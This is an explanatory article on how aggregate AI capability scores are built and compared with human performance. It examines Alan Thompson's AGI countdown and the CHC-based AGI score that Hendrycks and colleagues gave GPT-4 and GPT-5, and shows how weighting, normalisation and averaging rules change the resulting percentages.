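# "97% of human capability": how aggregate AI scores are compared with human performance, and what the comparisons show

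## How many test results become one percentage of human level

"97% of human capability" is an aggregate score, a single number that combines several tests or judgements to express how close an artificial intelligence (AI) system comes to people. Researchers, institutes and independent commentators all publish such scores. The 97% figure comes from *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, a widely shared web page where the count stood at 97% in the first half of 2026. To interpret a score like this, readers need to know what it is a percentage of, which tasks it covers and which people represent "human". These vary so much between measures that two scores of 97% may have almost nothing in common.

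Most of these numbers start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, it might contain a thousand exam questions and use the share of right answers as the score. A human baseline is the score of a particular group of people on those tasks. The 100% mark is often called AGI (artificial general intelligence), which means AI at human level across a broad range of tasks, but there is no agreed level or range. The countdown sets the mark at the average (median) human, while Hendrycks and colleagues, in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), require an AI to "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, thinks human level is a natural place to draw the line, but points out that range and skill are both matters of degree, so any line is ultimately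 arbitrary.

### Tasks, people, scales and weights

Calculating a percentage of human level requires five choices: which tasks to include, which people to compare against, how to put different scores on one scale, how much weight to give each test, and how to combine them. Statisticians who rank countries by competitiveness or innovation have the same problem, and much of what follows draws on the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

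AI benchmark makers put less thought into choosing tasks than psychologists do. Designers of psychological tests first define a trait and then write questions that should depend on it. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), benchmark makers mostly want to rank models, and often just average accuracy over the tasks they have. If those tasks include no physical work and no projects that last for weeks, a model can score 100% without being able to do either. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) observes that passing tests in law, mathematics and coding is as consistent with being good at short tasks in familiar formats as it is with general capability. More questions of the same kind, even on other subjects, cannot show which explanation is right.

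The percentage also depends on which people the model is compared with. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly is at 67% of human level if the humans are specialists who score 90%, and at 150% if they are passers-by who score 40%. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark's makers report human performance and explain how they obtained it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, also requires developers to state how many people took part and how the human test differed from the model's.

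Then the scores have to become comparable, which is the job of normalisation. One test may count right answers and another points in a game. Dividing the model's score by the human score removes the unit; the OECD lists this method as "distance to a reference". It goes wrong wherever a system can score without knowing anything. On a test with four options per question, blind guessing yields 25%, so if people score 90%, a random guesser is already at 28% of human level. The usual remedy is to subtract that floor from both scores:

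human-normalised score = (model score − floor) / (human score − floor)

A model that scores 60% on this test has a plain ratio of 60/90, or 67%. Correcting for chance lowers this to (60 − 25)/(90 − 25) = 35/65, or 54%, a 13-point difference that comes entirely from the choice of method.

Correcting for guessing can exaggerate a small lead when people score barely above chance, because the denominator is then tiny. If people score 30% on a four-option test and the model scores 35%, the formula gives 10/5, or 200% of human level, for a lead of five points. The highest possible result also varies between tests. With a floor of zero, a perfect model reaches 111% on a test where people score 90, and 167% where they score 60, so a model can get further above 100% on tests that people find hard. Reynolds argues that putting a legal test and a quantitative test on the same scale from zero to one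 does not make a gain of 0.05 the same amount of improvement on both.

Most aggregates simply count every component equally, which the OECD handbook considers a choice of weights like any other. Equal weighting treats all the components as worth the same, and if two of them measure nearly the same thing, that thing counts double. The handbook recalculated the Technology Achievement Index, a ranking of countries, with several sets of weights. Using the same data, Korea came fifth with equal weights and second with weights from a procedure in which experts compare the indicators two at a time.

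### One model, six percentages

An example shows how the rule for combining scores works. Suppose people score 90, 80 and 60 out of 100 on three equally weighted tests. The tests have no multiple-choice questions, so the floor is zero. Model A scores 95, 88 and 6, which is 106%, 110% and 10% of the human scores. Model B scores 67.5, 60 and 45, which is 75% of the human score on each test.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | The question behind the figure |
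|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the ratios | 75% | 75% | How close is the model on average, if a surplus on one test may pay for a shortfall on another? |
| Mean, each ratio capped at 100% | 70% | 75% | How much of the human standard has it reached, with no credit for going beyond? |
| Geometric mean | 49% | 75% | How close is it on average, if halving one ratio cancels out doubling another? |
| Median | 106% | 75% | How does it do on the middle test? |
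| Worst test | 10% | 75% | How far below people does it fall where it is weakest? |
| Share of tests at or above the human score | 67% | 0% | On how many of the tests does it at least match people? |

The geometric mean is the cube root of the product of the three ratios, and the median is the middle ratio when they are sorted by size. All twelve figures are arithmetically correct, so a company could put Model A at 106% of human level and a critic could put it at 10% without either making a mistake in the calculation. The rule also determines which model is ahead. The two models tie on the ordinary mean, A wins easily on the median, and B wins on the geometric mean.

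Some of the figures can also stay the same when a score changes a lot. Model A's median would stay at 106% if its third score dropped to zero. Its share of tests matched would stay at 67% if that score rose from 6 to 59, one point short of the human result. The weight given to each test also affects the results. Counting the third test twice would lower A's ordinary mean from 75% to 59% and leave B's unchanged. Replacing the first test with three near-copies of itself would instead raise A's mean to 87%.

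These rules differ in compensability, the extent to which strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. The ordinary mean is compensatory. The worst-test rule is non-compensatory, since nothing the model does on other tests can raise the result. The geometric mean is in between, which the OECD illustrates with two imaginary countries, one with the values 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators and the other with 6 on each. Both have an ordinary mean of 6, but the first country's geometric mean is only 2.14, while the second's is 6. One extra point on the second indicator raises the first country's geometric mean by 19% and the second's by only 4%, so this rule gives countries more incentive to work on their weaknesses.

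Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts the whole range into a single formula. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the generalised mean is

M(p) = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The formula gives the ordinary mean at p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more, at p = −1. As p decreases without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati applied the formula to ten published ability scores for OpenAI's GPT-5 and got 58% at p = 1, 16% at p = 0 and 0% at p = −1.

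The low score under the strict rules does reflect a missing ability, but the exact figure of 16% may depend on a constant chosen for technical convenience. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, and a geometric mean that includes a zero is zero. To avoid that, Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth. With ten scores in the mean, using one thousandth instead would have roughly doubled the result.

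The right rule depends on the use. Reynolds allows that a compensatory total may be acceptable in an index that only describes. It is unacceptable where one failure spoils the whole, as when a legal memo cites a case that nobody can find, because good marks in arithmetic do not make up for that failure. The OECD concludes from Arrow's impossibility theorem that no rule will satisfy everyone. The theorem, a result about voting, shows that no method of merging several rankings into one can have all the properties one would reasonably want.

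Each test score is itself an average over questions, so it also loses information. Reynolds reports a dataset in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores before and after, for 32 pairings of a model with a benchmark. In the median pairing, the overall score changed by less than one percentage point. Scores on individual questions changed by nearly seven points on average, but the increases and decreases cancelled out, so the models looked stable when judged by overall scores alone.

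### Why "97% of" needs a ratio scale

The discussion so far has assumed that it makes sense to take a percentage of a test score. In the early 1940s the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens sorted measurement scales by which operations on their numbers make sense. An ordinal scale, such as the one for mineral hardness, gives only an order. An interval scale also has equal steps. In Celsius, the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but zero is set by convention at the freezing point of water, so 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. A ratio scale has a true zero, as length and mass do. Kelvin is a ratio scale, so 20 kelvin is twice as hot as 10, an example given in *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018).

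Saying that one value is "97% of" another makes sense only on a ratio scale. For example, 19.4 °C is 97% of 20 °C, but if the same two temperatures are expressed in Fahrenheit, the first is 98% of the second.

A test score has a true zero as a count of right answers but not as a measure of ability, so a model's percentage of the human score depends on which questions the test includes. Suppose people correctly answer 90 of 100 questions and a model answers 60, which puts the model at 67% of the human score. Adding 100 easy questions that both answer perfectly raises the scores to 190 and 160 and puts the model at 84%, though neither has learned anything and the gap is still 30 questions. The comparison also changes if we count mistakes instead of right answers. If people get 98% right and a model gets 95%, the model is at 97% of the human score but makes two and a half times as many errors.

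Subtracting the guessing score still leaves a percentage that depends on the test, because different questions would give a different scale. The scale sets guessing at 0% and the human score at 100%, so the 54% in the four-option example means a score 54% of the way from guessing to the human score on that one test.

Stevens classed raw scores as ordinal measurements, in a table reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*. Applied strictly, that classification rules out most of the six percentages in the table above. According to *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (2021), a paper on evaluating search engines, the median requires at least an ordinal scale, the ordinary mean at least an interval scale, and the geometric and harmonic means a ratio scale. This is awkward because the geometric mean, which reveals Model A's failure, has a stricter requirement than the median, which hides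 it.

Not all statisticians accept such prohibitions. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that people who apply Stevens's types today ignore both the classical criticisms and decades of work in data analysis. Averages of test scores can be useful, for instance to rank models or to predict how they will do on similar questions. But going from "97% of the human score" to "97% of human capability" makes a claim about the capability the scores are meant to measure, and that claim requires a scale on which zero means no capability.

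*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes grading each question by the share p of the world's population that could answer it, with the level L = −log(p) to some base B. A question that everybody can answer has level 0. With a base of 10, level 1 means that one person in ten succeeds, and level 3 one in a thousand. The researchers treat the result as a ratio scale and keep separate scales for separate abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge. The data are the weak point, because nobody has tested a sample of all humanity. The researchers instead ask a language model to extrapolate from the people who took a test to everyone else, and they check the method by predicting the results of whole samples from subgroups. It is also debatable whether level 2 is "twice" the ability of level 1 except by definition. But the scale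 makes it possible to say that a system can solve reasoning problems that one person in a thousand can solve, which is more concrete than a percentage of average human performance.

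## A countdown to AGI that stood at 97%

The 97% is the judgement of one person, Alan D. Thompson, an Australian AI consultant who used to chair Mensa International's committee for gifted families. He keeps the countdown on his website as a long table of news items from AI research and industry, many with a percentage attached. He gives 10% to the early theoretical work on computing and neural networks, and 20% to the Transformer, the network design that Google published in 2017 and most language models now use. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 brought the count to 30% in 2020, and GPT-4 brought it to 48% in March 2023. It reached 88% in December 2024 with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. The count was 97% from January to June 2026, 98% from July and 99% from September, and it was still 99% in November.

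| Year | Count at the end of the year | Points gained | Largest single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 1 | AI-designed circuits in Google's chips (1) |
| 2022 | 39% | 8 | Gato, a DeepMind model that plays games, chats and controls a robot arm (8) |
| 2023 | 64% | 25 | GPT-4 (6) |
| 2024 | 88% | 24 | o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (5) |
| 2025 | 96% | 8 | Two home and factory robots, Figure's Helix system and 1X's NEO (2 each) |
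| 2026, to November | 99% | 3 | Three steps of 1 |

### How a news item moves the count

Thompson reads an announcement, decides whether it brings AI closer to his definition of AGI, and writes down a figure. Each entry has a month, a summary, links and either a percentage or the label "INFO", which means the entry does not change the percentage. He publishes no formula, no weights for different abilities and no error range, so nobody else could calculate 97% from the same news.

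Two entries show how much the count depends on Thompson's judgement. Both address the same problem, which is that most language models stop learning once their training ends. In November 2025 he raised the count from 95% to 96% for Nested Learning, a Google design for a model that keeps changing itself during use. In April 2026 ByteDance and Peking University published another way for a model to update itself in use. Thompson labelled it INFO and called it a "stepping stone", not the breakthrough he was waiting for. He may be right that Google's work matters more, but readers can't check because he doesn't say what result would count as a breakthrough.

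The countdown reached 97% in January 2026 with an entry about a plan by Google and Boston Dynamics, which "aim to integrate" Google's Gemini Robotics models with Atlas, a humanoid robot. Thompson quotes the companies' hopes for the project but gives no test result. By June, he had added five more entries, all about robots, and the count was still at 97%.

Thompson's countdown has the advantage of a public record. He dates every entry, gives a reason and links to the source, so a critic can dispute a single step without rejecting the whole series. He also doesn't seem to revise old values quietly. Entries that appear in both the March 2025 copy of his page and the newest one have the same percentages, although he has since added an entry about a smell sensor and removed one about a rumour.

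Many announcements of AGI specify much less than Thompson's countdown does. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said that he personally thought so too. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Thompson has a written definition, and he left his count unchanged after Astra because he was waiting for progress in learning, dexterity and the senses. He had also left it unchanged in March 2026, when the physicist Mark Gubrud, who says he invented the term AGI, declared it achieved. Compared with these claims, the countdown can fairly be called "conservative".

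### Median human or better than any human

Thompson gives more than one written definition of AGI. He first sets AGI at the level of the median human, and artificial superintelligence at the level of a human expert in practically any field. He then gives a "slightly stricter" definition of AGI as a machine that understands the world as well as or better than any human in practically every field and can also act physically. His short version is a machine "as good or better than a human in every aspect".

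These are very different standards. Matching *any* human in practically every field means matching the best surgeon and the best mathematician, which is more than his own definition of superintelligence requires. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, Thompson puts the average person's score at 34.5% and experts' at 89.8%. A machine could be at 97% of the median standard and still be far from the stricter one.

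The entries mix the two. In December 2023 Thompson raised the count from 61% to 64% for FunSearch, a DeepMind system that found new solutions to an open problem in mathematics. The median human can't do that, so a machine at the median level wouldn't need to either. New mathematics may be evidence of good general reasoning, which the median human does have, but the count has no rule for how much reasoning a mathematical result demonstrates. Thompson later became stricter. Gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad left the count at 94% in July 2025, and he now records most new discoveries on a separate checklist for superintelligence.

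The physical requirement has a larger effect on the percentage. A reader objected that Stephen Hawking was no less intelligent for being unable to move. Thompson answered that Hawking had been able-bodied for more than two decades, that intelligence includes dealing with new physical situations, and that the major IQ tests for children involve handling objects such as blocks. Hawking's youth supports the idea that a body helps intelligence develop, but it doesn't show that intelligence still needs one afterwards, which the reader disputed.

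Without this requirement, the count might well have reached 100%. In September 2026 Thompson wrote that average people no longer reliably beat the best models on any public text-only benchmark. The last one he knew of where they did was SimpleBench, a set of trick questions. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on it, and a group of nine people scored 83.7%. Thompson also rejects the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, partly because it leaves out physical abilities. That score gave GPT-5 less than 60% when his own count was 95%.

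### The count against its own milestones

Thompson linked abilities to three points on the scale. At around 50%, AI should be helpful, honest and harmless, with a focus on truthfulness. At around 60%, a language model should control a robot that moves and handles things on its own. At around 80%, a robot should pass the coffee test.

The count reached 50% in June 2023, but in February 2025, when it stood at 90%, Thompson reported that GPT-4.5 still had a hallucination rate of 19% on PersonQA, a test designed to provoke invented answers. The count passed 60% in December 2023, when he raised it from 56% to 61% for Gemini Ultra, a Google model that works with text, images, audio and video but has no body. He had already listed robots connected to language models, including Boston Dynamics' robot dog Spot with ChatGPT, so he may have considered the requirement met before then.

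The clearest case is the coffee test. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes it as a proposal, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, that AGI will have arrived when a machine can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Passing the test would then mean 100%, but Thompson puts it at about 80%. His count passed 80% in September 2024 because of o1, a model without a body. That same month he noted that 1X's humanoid robot NEO had made coffee in an unfamiliar house, but he labelled the item INFO and put a question mark after "navigate available tools". His checklist marks the coffee test as failed for 2025, the year the count reached 96%.

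That checklist comes from a sketch of the median human, who may be a 30-year-old woman from India. She speaks two languages, scores about 1050 out of 1600 on the SAT, and can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and assemble IKEA furniture. Thompson lists fifteen abilities, of which seven are cognitive, six sensory and two physical. He marks furniture assembly as passed for 2026, yet he wrote in July 2026 that the IKEA test "remains open" and still called it open in November. He also marks touch as passed for 2025. That row covers temperature, texture and pressure, but temperature and texture are still listed as open in a note from November 2026.

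The countdown's 97% also can't be the share of the checklist's fifteen rows that AI has passed, because fourteen passes would give 93% and fifteen would give 100%.

### Success rates behind 97% and 98%

The last entry at 97% is T-Rex, a system for robot hands that react to touch. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested it on 12 tasks with a two-armed robot, making 16 attempts at each task and varying the position and rotation of the objects. The robot succeeded 65% of the time on average, with rates of 96% for flipping a page, 75% for transferring an egg, 47% for opening a lock and 35% for screwing in a light bulb. The researchers gave partial credit on tasks with several stages, so the robot may have completed a smaller share of its attempts. For complex skills, they also trained the system beforehand on about 100 demonstrations of the task.

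T-Rex did much better than the six other systems in the comparison, the strongest of which averaged 35%. But Niu and colleagues describe opening a lock with a key as effortless for humans. If people would succeed at these tasks nearly every time, T-Rex is at about two thirds of human level.

Whether dexterity at 65% is compatible with a total of 97% depends on how much weight dexterity has. If AI were at full human level in everything else, the total would be 97% if dexterity made up about 9% of human capability. Thompson also listed learning and the senses as unfinished, so the weight would have to be smaller than that. Physical skill might deserve a weight of 9% or a much larger one, but Thompson gives no weights, so readers can't tell what he assumed.

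The May 2026 entry, on Genesis AI's GENE-26.5, describes a robot that cooks, handles lab equipment and solves a Rubik's Cube, but gives no success rates. In July Thompson moved the count to 98% for Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2. It unscrewed light bulbs in 92% of attempts but screwed them in only 36% of the time, closed a ziplock bag in 40% of attempts and picked things up from the floor in 46%. The 36% for screwing in bulbs is almost the same as T-Rex's 35%, on the same type of hand. The robots and test conditions differed, and with 16 attempts per task one success changes the score by about six points, so the one-point difference doesn't show that either system is better. Both results are far below what an ordinary person can do, as Thompson acknowledges in his note on the furniture test.

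### Pooling the abilities of many systems

Thompson defines AGI as a machine, but no single machine has all the abilities in his count. o3 contributed mathematics, T-Rex contributed finger control, and other companies' robots contributed walking and carrying. The early columns of his checklist are named after models, GPT-4 and Gemini, the next is labeled "LLM + Robot", and the last two are labeled only with a year. So a tick under 2026 means that some system could do the task.

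In a September 2026 entry on Helix 2.5, a robot system from the company Figure, Thompson states this as a rule: "demonstrated capability across systems is sufficient". He had seemed to expect more in February 2025, when he wrote that the count would reach 100% as soon as the combination of multimodal models and humanoid robots came to life.

Pooling can make the total much higher than the score of any system in it. If three systems can each do a different one of three jobs at human level and can't do the other two at all, the pooled score is 100%, though each system alone scores 33%. A person who can do all three jobs can also use the skills together. Assembling a wardrobe, for example, means reading the instructions, finding the right screw, feeling when it grips and noticing that a panel is upside down. Having a separate system that can do each of these doesn't show that any single machine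 could build the wardrobe.

The AGI Society raises the same problem with a case from mathematics. Shortly after the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. If the proof holds, it is evidence that OpenAI can build a model able to find it, but not that Astra could have done so.

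A pooled count is useful for measuring how much of human ability the industry has reproduced in at least one system, and an ability that exists in one system may soon appear in others. Companies also connect systems. In Gemini Robotics 2, for example, one model plans the work and directs the robots. But a connected system has to be tested as a whole, because errors accumulate. If a job has four steps and each independently succeeds 90% of the time, the job succeeds only about 66% of the time.

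### Unequal points and failed forecasts

A newsletter by Dylan Curious reported an earlier value of the count as "94% of the way to AGI". That wording suggests that 6% of the distance remained, which would be right only if every point stood for the same amount of progress. The newsletter also called Thompson a former OpenAI safety researcher, a job his own biography doesn't mention.

The entries give no reason to think so. In February 2024, Thompson gave four points to Sora, OpenAI's video generator, which is more than he gave to everything that happened in the first eleven months of 2026. When the count was at 98%, he said progress was still needed on adaptive learning, dexterity and the senses. That left two points for all three, half of what he gave Sora.

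In 2023 several readers fitted curves to the series to predict when it would reach 100%, and Thompson published the results. Two of the forecasts came from GPT-4, based on the milestones and percentages up to then.

| Forecast made | Method | Predicted date for 100% | Actual count at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | GPT-4 | 18 July 2025 | 94% |
| July 2023 | Polynomial regression (a smooth curve through the points) | October 2026 | 99% |
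| October 2023 | A reader's chart | July 2026 | 98% |
| December 2023 | GPT-4 | 26 January 2025 | 88% |

All four forecasts were too early. The December forecast was based on the most data but missed by the most points, probably because the count had just jumped from 56% to 64% within a month. Continuing that year's 25-point rise at the same rate would have brought the count to 100% by the middle of 2025.

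A curve fitted to these scores predicts Thompson's future decisions, and his decisions changed. He awarded about 25 points a year in 2023 and 2024, 8 in 2025 and 3 in 2026, while he continued to describe progress in robotics as exponential. The last abilities may be harder, and he may also have become more careful near 100%, since a count that reaches 100% can't rise further and invites everyone to check it. The scores alone can't distinguish between these explanations. The last point would take about two weeks at the 2023 pace and three to four months at the 2026 pace. It still has to cover furniture assembly and a robot's sense of temperature and texture.

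## A score built on human intelligence tests: GPT-5 at 57%

In October 2025, when Thompson's count stood at 95%, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and more than thirty co-authors gave GPT-5 a score of 57%. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, lists the tasks, the points for each and, for many of them, a pass mark, none of which the countdown has. A reader who disagrees with the score can use the list to find the points to dispute.

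Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with one well-educated adult, not with the combined knowledge of all educated people. They leave out movement and touch because they want to measure mental ability rather than sensors and limbs. They also leave out economic value, since a product like the iPhone can generate billions of dollars in revenue without being generally intelligent.

### Ten abilities from the study of human intelligence

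The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a model of human intelligence named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The evidence for it comes mostly from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which test results go together. Psychologists give many tests to a large group of people and measure how closely each pair of results is related. If people who know many words also tend to know many facts, but are only slightly quicker than others at comparing shapes, then the word and fact tests probably draw on a shared ability, and the shape test mostly on another.

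About a century of such studies led to a model with three levels. The bottom level consists of dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a list of digits. The middle level groups these into broad abilities, such as working memory. The top level is general intelligence, or *g*, which stands for the tendency of people who do well on one kind of test to do well on the others. By the 2000s the designers of almost all major one-to-one intelligence tests had adopted the model, openly or in effect.

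Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities to AI and made each worth 10 points, for a maximum score of 100. The points within an ability are divided unevenly. In hearing, for example, speech recognition is worth 4 and musical judgement 1.

A person computes the score by hand, giving the system tasks like those in the paper, judging the results and adding up the points. Some pass marks are based on existing benchmarks. For example, scoring more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, normally earns both points for arithmetic. For other tasks, the paper gives only examples. To test memory, a grader might show the system a new 3,000-word story, give it 48 hours' worth of other material, open a new session and ask about the plot.

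This makes the score harder to game than a fixed set of questions, because graders can reword a question that a company may have trained on, or switch to a better test. It also makes the score harder to reproduce. Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to arrive at different totals, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They tested induction, which is worth 4 points, with two private sets of pattern puzzles, so an outsider can't repeat that part exactly.

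### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern of shapes | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Watch a film and answer questions about it | 2 | 4 |
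| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Write down speech recorded in a noisy place | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the colour of an image as quickly as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

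Of the 30 points that GPT-5 gained over GPT-4, 11 came from knowledge, language and mathematics, 10 from vision and hearing, 7 from reasoning and 2 from working memory. It gained nothing in speed or in either kind of long-term memory.

To get all 10 points for mathematics, a model must handle arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus, up to problems from American school competitions and undergraduate courses. A model that can also prove new theorems gets the same 10 points.

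The zero for long-term memory storage means that GPT-5 failed to carry new information from one session to the next. ChatGPT could already refer back to past conversations, as Thompson had noted in April 2025, though OpenAI warned that it didn't retain every detail. But Hendrycks and colleagues are wary of "capability contortions", their term for using a strength in one area to cover for a weakness in another. Their main example is the context window, the material a model can take in at once. If a programmer loads an entire codebase into it, the model will seem to remember the project, but this takes a lot of computation and fails when a job builds up material over days or weeks. Whether the zero is fair depends partly on whether we want to score the model or the product, since a customer may not care how a product remembers things.

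The marking is also coarse. A model earns the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations only if its hallucination rate is below 5% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without using a search engine. A model with a rate of 6% gets zero, as does one with a rate of 50%. Visual perception has five tasks, and a model gets 2 points for being good at one of them and 4 for being good at all five, so GPT-5's 2 points could mean it is good at anywhere from one to four.

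The version of GPT-4 in this comparison could not process images or audio, so it lost all 20 points for vision and hearing, and another 8 for working memory that involves sounds or images. Together these account for 28 of the 73 points it missed. CHC theory treats vision, hearing and working memory as separate abilities, but GPT-4 lost these points for much the same reason.

GPT-5's profile dates from 2025, and some results from 2026 concern tasks on which it lost points. A model earns the 2 points for visual reasoning only if it scores above 80% on each of five benchmarks. One of these is ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 87% on it in October 2026, according to Thompson's entry on the model. In the same month, he reported a Google Research method that let a model learn two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other without forgetting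 the first. The memory tests measure this type of learning, but with stories, faces and instructions from earlier sessions. Neither result provides a new total, which would require grading one model on all ten abilities.

### Other weights and other averages

Hendrycks and colleagues describe equal weights as one reasonable choice among many. If knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted twice, GPT-5's 29 points in those three abilities would raise its score to (57 + 29)/130, or 66%. If reasoning, working memory and both kinds of long-term memory counted twice instead, its 15 points in those four would bring the score to (57 + 15)/140, or 51%. The two scores differ by 15 points, which is half the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The first weighting might suit someone who wants a system to draft and check documents, and the second someone who wants it to learn a job.

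| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (the published score) | 27% | 57% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count twice | 35% | 66% |
| Reasoning, working memory and both long-term memory abilities count twice | 24% | 51% |
| Fourati's coherence score | 7% | 24% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest ability | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero on memory storage, so they tie under the two strictest rules, even though GPT-5 scored higher on seven abilities and no lower on the rest.

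The plain sum has the opposite problem, and Hendrycks and colleagues warn that it "could be misleading". They imagine a system that scores 90% in total but 0% on long-term memory storage. That is the highest total possible without this ability, so the system would be perfect at the other nine, but it would have a form of amnesia that severely limits its use. They also compare the mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power; in a sum, high scores can offset low ones. They recommend publishing the full profile along with the total.

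Fourati proposes a compromise between the sum and the strict rules. He takes his generalised mean M(p), which gets stricter as p falls, and averages it over all values of p from −1 to 1:

coherence score = ½ ∫₋₁¹ M(p) dp

On a graph of M(p) this is the area under the curve, divided by the width of the range. A system with equal scores in all ten abilities has a flat curve and keeps its ordinary average. GPT-5's curve drops almost to zero once p is negative, which leaves an average of 24%. (Fourati and Thompson both use a total of 58% for GPT-5, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.)

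The tiny constant that Fourati substitutes for zero matters much less here than it does for the geometric mean. With a true zero, GPT-5 would still get about 22%, compared with 24%. The range of p matters more. Averaging from 0 to 1 would have given GPT-5 about 46%. Fourati chose −1 to 1 because he considered it strict, but not so strict that most scores collapse. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't establish that 24% is the right score.

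He also supports his scores by pointing out that they are close to results on difficult reasoning benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence because it covers two models, each on a different benchmark, and there is no particular reason for a percentage of puzzles solved to match an average over ten abilities.

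Fourati's measure is more useful for showing where an improvement would matter. He simulated a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its total on the published scale would rise only from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from zero to about 54%. If memory does hold back everything else, the change in the geometric mean better indicates how much more useful the system would become.

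He also applied strict averages inside the abilities, where GPT-5's reasoning fell from 70% to 19% and its hearing from 60% to nearly zero. The coarse marking is a problem here, because a geometric mean treats missing a pass mark the same as having no ability at all. GPT-5's only zero in reasoning is for adaptation, a card-sorting test worth 1 point, and it means only that GPT-5 missed the pass mark.

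### What 100% means

Hendrycks and colleagues say that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, which is more than a typical graduate has done. The pass marks vary widely. For speed, a system has to match the average well-educated adult. For most of the academic knowledge, it needs the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American pupils take for university credit. That grade often puts a candidate at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who take the exam. Full marks for induction require a result at the 90th percentile or above on the pattern puzzles. By definition, only one person in ten can reach that level, so at most one in ten could score 100% overall.

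Other requirements are easier than "mastery" suggests, or don't correspond to a human ability. Full marks in science require only two of physics, chemistry and biology. Three points in vision are for generating pictures and short videos, such as a bear catching a fish. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that people can't do this directly, but include it as a sign of the ability to turn ideas into images.

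"A Definition of AGI" reports no sample of people who took the whole battery. The human figures come from separate tests with separate groups, so we can't tell from them what an educated adult would score in total. GPT-5's 57% is its share of the available points, which would equal a share of human performance only if educated adults averaged 100 points. If they averaged 80, GPT-5's 57 points would be 71% of their score.

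Testing a few hundred adults on all ten abilities would provide that baseline and show how uneven people's profiles are. Very few healthy adults would probably get zero for remembering a story or a phone number from two days earlier, so a person with 57 points would have a very different profile from GPT-5's.

### Whether the ten abilities apply to AI systems

Comparing people and AI systems on one scale assumes what psychologists call measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. An arithmetic test with word problems in English can violate this assumption. Native speakers' scores mostly reflect their arithmetic, but the scores of people still learning English also reflect their reading. A native speaker and a learner can therefore get the same score with different arithmetic skills.

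CHC theory comes from comparing people, who have similar brains and senses and learn in broadly similar ways. It describes which human abilities vary together, and the abilities of AI systems may not follow the same pattern. A person who can solve university-level calculus can almost always remember yesterday's lesson, whereas GPT-5 gets full marks for the first and none for the second.

Even when people and AI systems take the same test, their scores can have different causes. A person's speed partly reflects how their brain processes information. An AI system's speed depends partly on the chips and on how many other customers are using them, so the same model could gain points by moving to faster hardware. A factual exam question samples what a pupil has learned from a few years of lessons, but a language model may have seen thousands of similar questions with their answers.

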